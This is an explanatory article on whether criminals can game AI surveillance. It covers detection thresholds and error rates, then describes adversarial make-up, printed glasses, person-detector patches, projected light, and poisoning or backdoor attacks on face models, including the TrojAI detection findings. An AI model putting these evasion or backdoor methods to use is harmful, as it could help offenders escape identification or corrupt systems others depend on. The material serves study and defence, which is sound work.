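# Can criminals game AI surveillance systems? What is known about attacking recognition models

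## What is an AI surveillance system, and what would count as gaming it?

An AI surveillance system is a set of cameras connected to software that finds people, faces, vehicles or number plates in the footage and matches them against stored lists. The software learns to tell faces apart by training on many example images, rather than by following rules written by people. A *recognition model*, such as a face matcher or a plate reader, is a trained model that identifies who or what is in an image. Police use these systems to look for wanted people and stolen cars, and shops use them to spot people they have banned.

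AI surveillance systems are now common. POST, the science and technology office of the UK Parliament, reported in April 2026 that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition. The government is paying for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50, enough for at least one per force, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. In the United States, the larger network is made up of license plate readers. Flock Safety, the leading vendor, told Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) that it has over 120,000 cameras across the country. Outsiders can check that figure only roughly, because the vendors do not publish camera locations. Volunteers had mapped 133,607 plate readers by August, about 110,000 of them Flock's, SlashGear reported in *How Many Flock Cameras Are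 In The US?* (2026), and their map is probably incomplete. Private systems are also being connected to the police. Facewatch, a company that runs face recognition for British shops, will soon alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper walks in, Stan (2026) wrote in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*.

### From the camera to the arrest

Suppose a woman with an outstanding warrant walks down a shopping street past a police van with cameras. The cameras produce a stream of still frames. A *detector* marks each face it finds in a frame, and a face it misses never reaches the later stages. A *tracker* links the marked faces from frame to frame, so that the software treats fifty pictures of her as one person.

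The recognition model then turns her face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. The model has been trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software scores her embedding for similarity against every entry on the police *watchlist*, the stored set of faces they are looking for. If the best score reaches the *threshold*, which the operator sets in advance, officers nearby get an alert. London's Metropolitan Police says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that its typical threshold is 0.64 and its minimum is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

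An officer on the ground looks at the alert and decides what to do, but needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest, according to the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If the software finds no match, it immediately deletes the scanned person's biometric data.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that an attack which blinds the detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the person's identity over time. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a commercial product for British police, gives an example. The Corsight software groups consecutive frames of one person into a single "appearance", and the laboratory recorded the highest-scoring match for each.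 A system of this kind raises an alert when the highest similarity score between any frame of the person and any watchlist picture reaches the threshold, so one clear view of the face is enough. The watchlist may also hold several pictures of the person, since official guidance encourages police to include more than one where they have them.

### One face or many, now or later

At an automated border gate, the model compares the traveller's face with a single picture, the one in the passport she presents. This is a *one-to-one* check. The street camera makes a *one-to-many* search. The woman has not told anyone who she is, so the model compares her face with those of everybody on the list. Someone trying to cheat the street camera aims to avoid a match. At the gate, a failed match only sends the traveller to a human official, so an impostor has to pass as the passport's owner.

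A one-to-many search also has more chances of producing a coincidental match. The National Physical Laboratory assumes that, as long as errors are rare, a list ten times as long gives ten times as many false alerts. At one commonly used setting, it expects about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by for a list of 18,000 faces. That is roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons of two faces, and the model needs to be about that accurate for the alerts to be manageable.

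As well as using live cameras, police search for suspects' faces after an incident. They take a picture of a suspect from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media and compare it with pictures taken of people in custody. British police run around 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million pictures, according to the official summary *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The software returns likely candidates, a trained operator compares them by eye, and the result counts as intelligence, not evidence. Police identified 127 suspects this way after the August 2024 disorder that followed the Southport killings.

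Plate readers keep more data because they photograph every vehicle that passes. Seets (2026) explains in *What We Know* that a network of readers can reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks. The Texas Tribune (2026) found in state records that some police searches run through more than 7,000 camera networks. Officers can also search without a plate number, using a car's colour, scratches or bumper sticker, as Engadget describes in *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Flock said in August 2026 that it was cutting its default storage period from 30 days to one week in some places.

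If footage is stored, an evader has to defeat later searches as well as the first. She can control her appearance only on the day she is filmed, but investigators who still have the footage can search it again using a different frame, a longer watchlist or a newer model.

### Two errors and one threshold

A recognition system can fail by making a *false match*, where it mistakes a person for someone else on the list, or a *missed match*, where a listed person passes without triggering an alert.

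Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the miss rate is 10%. The system wrongly flags about two of the 19,990 people who are not on the list. It flags nine of the ten who are and misses one. Officers therefore get about eleven alerts, two of them wrong. The share of wrong alerts is much higher than the false match rate because so few of the people walking past are on the watchlist.

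Police report much lower false match rates than that. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in a year, or about one in 250,000. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 people and produced one false alert, as Biometric Update reported in *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

Changing the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory tested this with video from 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff. The volunteers, most of them actors and extras, made nearly 4,000 walks. The laboratory compared the faces in the video with a list of 180,000 faces, then scaled the false alerts down to a more realistic list of 18,000. The first three columns below show its results, and the last two apply them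 to the imaginary crowd of 20,000.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alert rate | False alerts in the crowd | Missed, out of 10 listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 24 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 63 | 83.1% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 | 1.7 |

(Scores from different vendors' models are not comparable, so a 55 here has nothing to do with London's 0.64.)

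Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 nearly eliminates false alerts but almost triples the misses. It also makes deliberate evasion easier. If the woman's best frame would normally score 70, she has to lower that score by more than 15 points to be missed at a threshold of 55, but by only a little over 7 at 63. It is unclear how much this would help in practice, because the volunteers were not trying to hide. They were told to walk normally and not to look down at a phone. The laboratory acknowledged that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, and said that it focused on the faces the system did process. Its miss rates are therefore a baseline for people who make no effort to avoid recognition.

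A lower match threshold makes it harder for offenders to hide, but it also flags more innocent people who resemble somebody on file. In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that their software for retrospective searches produced more wrong suggestions for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, and they ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Many of the lost matches were presumably the wrong people, so the drop does not measure how many offenders the higher threshold would have missed. But the episode does show that pressure from police forces can affect where the threshold is set.

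False alerts are also easier to discover than missed matches, which leave no trace. An officer usually finds a false alert when checking it or stopping the person. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in London in 2024–25 were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many listed people walked past without setting one off. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Those totals are consistent with hardly anyone on the list taking the train, or with the cameras missing some who did, possibly because they evaded the system on purpose.

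### Causing the errors on purpose

Gaming a recognition system means deliberately causing one of these errors. *Evasion* makes the system fail to detect or recognise someone or something. *Impersonation* makes it mistake one person for another particular person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes between causing any wrong output and causing a specific one.

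An evader has to keep the score of every frame below the threshold against every picture of herself on the list. An impersonator has to score above the threshold against one chosen person, but may need to do so only once if the system keeps the best frame. Impersonation matters most at gates and other one-to-one checks, where the usual method is a *presentation attack*, which means showing the camera a mask, a photograph or some other artefact. Drivers can also evade a plate reader with a plate it cannot read, or impersonate another car by copying its plate.

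Someone can also escape notice by smashing a camera, breaking into its software or taking a different street. The recognition model makes no mistake in these cases, so a better model would not help.

Fooling the model may not be enough. A full rubber mask will defeat most face matchers, but on a shopping street it will also attract the attention of the officer standing next to the camera van. Whether an evasion has worked depends on the stage at which it is judged: the frame, the alert, the officer's decision, or a search of the footage six months later. Laboratory studies often test only whether the model fails on a frame, while an offender cares about whether that later search identifies them.

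Much also depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, she has the model itself and can calculate how each change to an image would move the score. In a *black-box* attack, she has no access to its inner workings, but she learns far more if she can submit pictures and read the scores than if she can only walk past and see whether anybody stops her. Black-box attackers usually design the attack on a *surrogate model*, one they do have, and hope it also works on the real target. Researchers call this *transfer*, and according to Nguyen and colleagues it makes black-box attacks a real physical threat. It is well established that attacks can transfer, but a given attack may not transfer to a given police system, and an offender will seldom be able to find out beforehand. The models belong to vendors, and even the settings may be secret. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused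 to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the national database now uses.

### Who wants to hide

Offenders have the most obvious motive to game a surveillance system, and they use the oldest methods. Nguyen and colleagues count armed robbers' masks as attacks on identification, alongside far more technical ones. Protesters may fear that police will identify them in a crowd. In Britain, they are generally allowed to cover their faces where recognition is in use, unless police have imposed a "section 60AA" order against disguises. The artist Leo Selvaggio had a mask made to look like his own face for other people to wear, as part of a project about surveillance.

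An evasion technique that works for a burglar also works for someone with good reason to stay out of sight, because a similarity score doesn't depend on why a face was hard to match. This makes it difficult to sort the research into helpful and harmful, and it means that a defence against burglars also works against those other people. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal police investigation found that an officer had used plate-reader data more than 40 times to track down a former partner, Axios reported.

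## How can a change in appearance make a model miss or misidentify someone?

Covering part of the face is the simplest way to interfere with face recognition. The detector may then miss the face, or the recognition model may fail to match it.

Everyday accessories rarely prevent detection. In the *Sejong Face Database* (2021), a collection of pictures of people in disguise, detectors found 98% to 100% of the faces with wigs, make-up or false moustaches. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, uploaded photographs to Facebook, whose detector found about 95% of people in hats and 96% of those in sunglasses. It found fewer of the faces with scarves, 88% in one set of photographs and 57% in another, where the scarves usually covered the nose as well as the mouth.

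A system may detect a face but still fail to recognise it. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked six product designers to imagine something wearable that would defeat face recognition. Working from intuition, the designers came up with 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 of the ideas on themselves, and 19 beat every combination of camera and software in the test, though most of the make-up failed.

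The team then had 39 people walk up to a camera in seven disguises. These included snoods (tubes of thin patterned fabric pulled up over the face), dusty safety goggles, and hats and glasses with built-in lights. Face models available at the end of 2022 recognised between 18% and 48% of the white participants in a snood, depending on its pattern. Newer models, which the team ran on the same videos in January 2024, recognised between 76% and 95%. Both sets of figures overstate the software's accuracy, because the researchers picked the best model for each disguise afterwards and the database held only 39 people. Even so, the improvement shows that someone who evades recognition at first could be identified later if investigators search the old footage again with a newer model.

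### Make-up against the early detectors

Around 2010, most software found faces with a method called Viola–Jones. It slides a window across the picture and puts each position through a series of 20 to 25 tests, which compare light and dark areas. For instance, the area around the eyes is normally darker than the skin nearby. The software rejects a window as soon as it fails one test. This makes the method fast, but it also means a disguise only has to make the face fail one test.

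The American artist Adam Harvey exploited this weakness in his master's thesis at New York University. He used bold make-up and hairstyles to reverse the light and dark areas that the detector relied on. He called the technique *computer vision dazzle*, or CV dazzle, after the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. In *CV Dazzle*, he reports testing five looks against four versions of the detector and blocking it in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs, lit and posed much like passport pictures.

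The security industry abandoned Viola–Jones between about 2013 and 2016, according to Harvey, who has advised against using the original looks since then. *Neural networks* replaced it. These are models made of many layers of simple calculations, whose settings come from training on examples. The training pictures typically include faces in poor light, at odd angles and half hidden by hair or hands. A network therefore learns to combine many partial cues, and can still detect a face when one of them is missing, for example when dark paint covers the nose.

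Wilber and colleagues reported that Facebook's detector could already find some, but not all, faces in dazzle make-up in 2016. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, ran a range of bold designs, including CV dazzle, through a commercial face service, which detected a face in every one. They also proposed a subtler make-up, but tested it mainly on still pictures with a Viola–Jones detector, which they acknowledge is outdated.

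Harvey designed two more looks in 2020, this time against neural networks, but by the end of 2021 he was pessimistic about the whole approach. In HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021), he said of neural networks that "attacking makes them stronger," because developers mostly use such attacks to fortify their models.

Make-up can still affect a modern face model if a computer works out where to put it. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), volunteers walked past two cameras connected to a face recognition system. The system identified them in 48% of frames when they wore no make-up and in 34% when they wore natural-looking make-up applied at random. When they wore the same kind of make-up in places chosen by a computer, the figure fell to 1.2%. That is about one frame in 80, so a system that raises an alert after a single matching frame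 might still catch someone on a long walk.

### Small changes that add up

Calculated make-up is a physical version of an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. A toy face detector shows why the calculation matters so much.

Suppose the detector's input is a picture of 10,000 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and detects a face if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01, so a bright pixel there counts towards a face, or -0.01, so it counts against one. A picture of the woman with the warrant scores 0.8.

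An attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. That is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture, which is too little to notice. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the detector no longer reports a face.

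If a coin toss decided whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore work well despite rain, blur and camera noise and still fail when somebody chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the score moves by εmn, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. If the weights stay the same size, doubling the number of pixels doubles the effect of the same barely visible change.

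A real recognition model has many layers, so no single list of weights describes it. But someone who has the model can calculate how its score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This set of responses is called the *gradient*, and an attacker can use it as they would use the weights in the toy detector. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same amount, using the gradient to choose whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The error rate of a simple model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were a quarter of the full brightness range, large enough to see, but people could still read the digits.

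They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the simple sum in the toy detector. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against that explanation, but the method works either way.

### From pixels to something wearable

Someone walking past a camera can't edit the picture it takes. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a recognition model every time when they could edit a digital photograph of a face directly, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing such a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than ten times as large as the changes meant to fool the model.

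Physical attacks therefore make large, visible changes to a small area, such as a pair of glasses or a square of cardboard. The attacker looks for one pattern that works under many conditions. In general form, the problem is to:

minimise E[ s( t(x, p) ) ] over all patterns p in P

Here x is a picture of the person, p is the pattern, and t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a particular distance, angle and light. The term s is the model's score for the resulting picture, and E is the average over many such conditions. P is the set of patterns that somebody could print or wear, which rules out colours a printer can't reproduce and detail too fine for a camera to capture. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the pattern as replacing the pixels it covers and leaving the others unchanged. Software starts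 with an arbitrary pattern, calculates which changes would lower the average score, makes them and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

This procedure lowers the average score, but an evader needs every score to be low. If 99 frames score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only about 0.11, but the system still has a clear match. The attacker can also average only over conditions she thought to include, which is one reason attacks often lose some of their effect outside the laboratory.

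### Moving away from one face or towards another

For faces, the score is usually the *cosine similarity* between two embeddings, one from the camera image and one from the stored picture. If the embeddings are a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow in space and divides by the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

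Evasion lowers the similarity to the person's own stored picture, and impersonation raises the similarity to somebody else's.

For a single picture, evasion is usually easier than impersonation because many different changes can work. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the woman's face normally scores 0.7 against her own picture. She needs to lose just over 0.2, and it doesn't matter in which direction her embedding moves. Her score against a particular stranger's picture probably starts near zero. Embeddings often contain 512 numbers, and two random directions in 512 dimensions nearly always have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. Real faces aren't random directions, but to pass as the stranger she still has to gain most of 0.5, and only movement towards that person's embedding helps.

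Other people's faces may also make impersonation harder. When Sharif and colleagues added patterned glasses to digital photographs, evasion worked every time against a model trained on 2,622 celebrities, while impersonation worked 92% of the time. They suggested that some attackers had to get past the regions the model assigned to other celebrities before reaching their target's.

### Attacking a model from outside

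All these calculations need the gradient, which an attacker can compute only for a model she has. Against a police system, she would have to use a black-box method, either sending the system repeated queries or designing the attack on a surrogate model.

In a query attack, the attacker submits a picture, reads the score, alters the picture and submits it again, keeping the changes that help. Testing the toy detector one pixel at a time would take about 10,000 queries, so practical methods change many pixels at once. Sharif and colleagues tried this on Face++, a commercial face recognition service that they had trained to recognise ten people. Their software pasted glasses onto a photograph, varied the colours and used the service's confidence scores to guide the next attempt. For each of four pairs of people, they tried three times to make one person pass as the other, and succeeded every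 time. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, depending on the pair. They did not print the glasses or try them on anyone.

The researchers could do this because Face++ accepted pictures from anyone with an account, returned its three best candidates with scores, and allowed 50,000 free queries a month. Someone walking past a camera van sees no score and can't keep testing if officers stop her. A query attack is realistic only for someone who can get access to the same model elsewhere, for instance through a vendor's online service or an insider's login. Even then, the operator may notice a long run of nearly identical pictures.

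Transfer avoids this problem because the attacker designs everything on her own surrogate model and has no contact with the target until the day of the attack. She needs a suitable model, pictures of herself and enough computing power. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues considered this too demanding because the attacker would have to train the surrogate herself. Today she can download a good face model for free, as Petrelli and colleagues did for their experiments.

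An attack designed on one model can be much less effective against another, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with networks that read handwritten digits. One network misread 89% of the adversarial examples they designed on that network itself, but 41% of those they designed on a larger network, which they had also trained to resist attack. An error rate of 41% is still a serious failure for a digit reader, but a similar drop could make a disguise unreliable for someone trying to walk past a police camera.

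### The printed glasses

The best-known physical attack on face recognition is the glasses that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016. It was a white-box attack, meaning they had full access to the models. They calculated a coloured pattern for each wearer, printed it on glossy paper and stuck it to the front of ordinary frames. The printed frames cost about 22 cents a pair and covered about 6% of the face image.

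Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test them against two models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included the three researchers. Each stood a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly while the camera took 30 to 50 pictures. Without the glasses, the models identified all three correctly in every picture.

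When three people wore glasses designed for evasion, the larger model misidentified all of them in every picture. The smaller model misidentified the first wearer in every picture and the second in 97%. The third wearer's first pair failed in every picture. He was the only one who wore glasses in the training pictures, and the researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with him. A bigger pair, covering 10% of the picture, raised his success rate to 80%.

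Impersonation worked much less consistently. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers also required the model to reach a minimum confidence before accepting a match.

| Model | Wearer | Target | Taken for the target | Taken for the target, with a minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second | The third wearer | 88% | 75% |
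| 10 people | Third | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The model misidentified the first wearer, a 41-year-old white man, as the actress Milla Jovovich, a mistake a human guard would be very unlikely to make. Some other targets were almost impossible to impersonate, and the researchers were not certain why.

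The study showed that an adversarial pattern designed on a computer could still fool a good face model when it was put on a cheap physical object. The researchers acknowledged that their conditions were unlike those on a street, since they controlled the light and the distance and an attacker outdoors might control neither. The models also had to choose among 10 or 143 people they had been trained to recognize, whereas a police system can report that nobody matches. An evasion counted as a success if the model's first choice was anyone other than the attacker.

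### Patches against person detectors

Some surveillance software detects whole people instead of faces, for example to raise an alarm when someone enters a closed building. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) presented what they believed was the first *adversarial patch* against a person detector. Earlier patches had targeted objects such as stop signs, which look much alike. A patch for people has to work on much more varied images because people differ in size, clothing and posture.

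The researchers targeted YOLOv2, a popular detector to which they had full access. For each part of a picture, it calculates one score for whether an object is present and others for what kind of object it is. The researchers pasted a patch onto people in a large set of street photographs, rotating, resizing and dimming it at random, and adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's scores.

With a patch that lowered only the score for "person", the detector still found 78% of the people it had found before. With one that lowered the score for the presence of any object, it found only 26%. It found 87% with a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. One patch designed to lower both scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

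These percentages come from patches added to photographs by computer. The researchers also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. They reported that it generally worked well when positioned correctly, but gave no success rate. The patch also worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. An intruder would need to know what kind of detector the building used and keep the patch facing the camera.

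Thys and colleagues suggested putting the pattern on a T-shirt. Other researchers did so in papers such as *Adversarial T-shirt!* and *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, both of which are cited in *DePatch* (2024), a paper on evading person detectors. Unlike cardboard, fabric folds and stretches as the wearer moves, so the designer has to account for those distortions as well as distance and light. Some teams have used more than one patch. Nguyen and colleagues describe a design with separate patterns for the face, arms and legs, which could keep at least one pattern in view when the person turns.

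A pattern that hides someone from a person detector won't necessarily hide her from face recognition. The face detector is a separate model with different weaknesses, and the face matcher normally receives only a cropped picture of the face, which may leave out almost all of a printed shirt.

### Light and clothing

An attacker can also change how a face looks by shining light on it. Light leaves nothing on the skin, and the wearer can switch it off. Cameras also pick up some wavelengths that people can't see, so an attack might show up in the picture without being obvious to an officer nearby. An early example was the Privacy Visor, glasses with infrared lights meant to wash out the wearer's face on camera, but Wilber and colleagues found that Facebook could still detect a face behind it in some pictures.

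Newer work uses software to design the light, as is done with printed patterns. In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) mounted ultraviolet lamps on a hat and searched computationally for an effective arrangement. They designed the attack for black-box conditions and for cameras at several angles, and they report a substantially higher success rate than before. The range of angles matters because people on a street rarely face the camera squarely.

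In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) projected a pattern of light onto a person's face to impersonate someone else. To calculate the pattern, they simulated how skin reflects the projected light and how a camera processes the image. An attacker using printed glasses or a mask has to make a new one for each target, but with a projector they only have to change the image. Projection also leaves the face uncovered, which may help the attacker get past systems that check for a real, live face.

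A projector is easier to use at a gate than on a street. Petrelli and colleagues point out that experiments with projected light usually place the projector well away from a person who stands still. They tried to make a wearable version and got a pattern to work on a bicycle helmet, but the helmet was too cumbersome for volunteers. They replaced it with a cap that shone coloured lights on the face, but most people wearing it were still recognisable.

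They also tested a straw hat with a ring of white lights under the brim. With the lights on, the older models recognised 55% of white participants and the newer ones 45%. It was the only disguise that worked better against the newer models for that group. For the eight Black participants, recognition rose from 75% to 88%. The researchers think bright light washes out the features of a pale face but makes those of a darker face easier to pick out. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the same device could make some people harder to recognise and others easier.

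Many companies now sell clothing meant to confuse recognition systems. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that buyers will rely on it. He argues that there is no reason to trust these products without serious testing, and that even a garment that passes a test could stop working when the software changes. The buyer would have no way of knowing that the camera's operator had installed an update.

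## Can a model be attacked through its training data or through words in the scene?

Disguises, patches and lights change what the camera sees. An attacker could instead change the model itself by tampering with the pictures it learns from, which researchers call *poisoning*. Crude poisoning makes a model less accurate, which its developers would probably notice. A *backdoor* is much harder to spot, because the model works normally until a hidden trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, appears in the picture.

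### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose an attacker wants a face model to identify anyone in a certain pair of red glasses as a man called Carter. She takes photographs of 50 people, adds the glasses to each, labels them all "Carter" and slips them into a training set of a million pictures.

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's settings to reduce its errors. The 50 people look nothing like each other, so the easiest way to reduce errors on all 50 pictures is to treat the glasses as strong evidence that the person is Carter. The other pictures don't contain the glasses, so the model still learns to recognise everyone else in the usual way.

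Suppose the developers then test the model on 10,000 new pictures. If nobody in them wears the glasses, the model does as well as a clean one. Even if five people wore them, the extra mistakes would lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. An ordinary accuracy test would expose the backdoor only if the testers already knew which trigger to include.

A police face matcher usually learns from pictures of strangers, not from the watchlist. A backdoor would therefore have to make the trigger dominate the embedding, so that everyone wearing the glasses ended up with nearly the same list of numbers. The system would then fail to match an offender wearing them to her own custody photograph.

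*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an attacker could gain access to a model or its training data. Developers often rely on public collections of data, or start from a model that somebody else trained, and no single organisation can check all of this material. Some collections are spread across many websites, so an attacker could buy a site whose registration has expired and replace the pictures on it. An insider could tamper with a model's training directly, as an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly did.

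Reese and colleagues report that some attacks have worked when only 0.005% of the training data was bad, which is 50 pictures in a million, though they don't give the figure for face recognition in particular. But few burglars could get 50 pictures into a vendor's training set. A foreign intelligence service, or a criminal group with someone inside the company, would have a better chance.

### Backdoors in face recognition

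*FoggySight* (2020), a paper about protecting photographs from face search, describes an early backdoor experiment. Researchers altered a small number of training photographs so that the model learned to mistake anyone displaying a certain pattern for somebody else. They then got this to work in the physical world, using a specific pair of glasses as the pattern. Sharif and colleagues had to calculate a pattern that exploited weaknesses a model already had, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger and train the model to respond to it.

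Later work has used less conspicuous triggers. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attack triggered by subtle make-up. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes an attack on the software that checks whether the face in front of a camera is live. After poisoning, that software can accept one kind of fake as real.

Finding the trigger is difficult even for someone who has the model. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to work out which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activated a backdoor planted in a face recognition model. The right accessory was among their method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

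Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that poisoning the training data is often unrealistic, because outsiders seldom have access to it. They instead attacked enrolment, the later step in which a system stores a new person's face. An insider enrols while wearing a specially calculated patch, and anybody else who wears the same patch can then pass as the insider, without any change to the model. The team tested this on six face models, five commercial services and three devices, and the success rate reached 100% in the best conditions. Blending two people's faces in a passport photograph exploits enrolment in a similar way.

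This attack is a serious threat to a building that uses face recognition to let people in. It is less useful to someone trying to avoid a police watchlist, because officers take the custody photographs themselves and would presumably ask her to remove a patch.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It started work in 2020. Testers, including a team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained many models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams then wrote software to tell them apart, and the testers ran it on models the teams had not seen.

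The teams settled on two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the numbers inside a model, without running it on any pictures. It is fast but works much less well on large models, where a backdoor leaves only a faint trace. *Trigger inversion* calculates, for each answer the model can give, what pattern would push the model into giving it. An answer that is unusually easy to force may indicate a backdoor. This takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach.

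Both approaches raise false alarms because clean models also learn to rely on misleading cues. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows in fields may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. The programme called such weaknesses "natural trojans", and an attacker may be able to exploit them without planting anything. Detection software also tended to fail when the teams moved it from one kind of model to another, so good results on general image models don't guarantee good results on face matchers.

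Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. In one round, the four best detection programs perfectly distinguished clean language models from backdoored ones. The researchers then tried the programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In a different round, performance dropped only slightly.

A backdoor that works only some of the time would help some attackers more than others. The report describes a competition in which a general image model had 16 planted triggers. Small patches, such as a green star, worked 92% to 98% of the time, but everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair, worked only 18% to 43% of the time. An intruder at a door could try again if the trigger failed. But a trigger that fails in most frames is almost useless to someone avoiding recognition on a shopping street, because a single good frame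 can produce a match.

Removing a detected backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was completely clean.

Reese and colleagues also say that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". The programme ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only moderately reassuring, because the methods can miss a lot. It is weaker evidence about commercial police software, since both approaches require access to the model itself, and a police force that buys a closed product may have no way to inspect it.

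### Altering your own photographs

Ordinary people can't access a vendor's training set, but they can alter the photographs they post online. This matters because companies such as Clearview AI have collected billions of photographs from the web to build face search systems, whose users include police.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented software that makes small changes, which they call "cloaks", to a person's photographs before she posts them. For each photograph, the software solves this problem:

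minimise distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(t) ), keeping δ too small to notice

Here x is the photograph, δ is the cloak, t is a picture of a very different-looking person, and Φ is the face model that produces the embeddings. In the researchers' example, the software cloaks pictures of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow so that their embeddings move towards those of the actor Patrick Dempsey. People still see Paltrow, but a company that collects the pictures stores the wrong embeddings under her name. When a street camera later films her real face, its embedding is far from the stored ones, and the system matches her to somebody else.

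An advantage of cloaking photographs is that a person doesn't have to wear anything. The researchers reported that cloaking protected people at least 95% of the time, and every time in tests on face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the collected photographs had no cloak, it still worked more than 80% of the time with the help of a decoy identity. The researchers acknowledged that few people control every picture of themselves, since friends, employers and newspapers post them too.

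Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, replied that the whole approach gives a false sense of security. They argue mainly that a user has to choose a cloak when she posts a photograph and can't change it once a company has copied the photograph. The company can then wait for a better model and run it on the old photographs, so the cloak has to defeat every future model for as long as her face stays recognisable.

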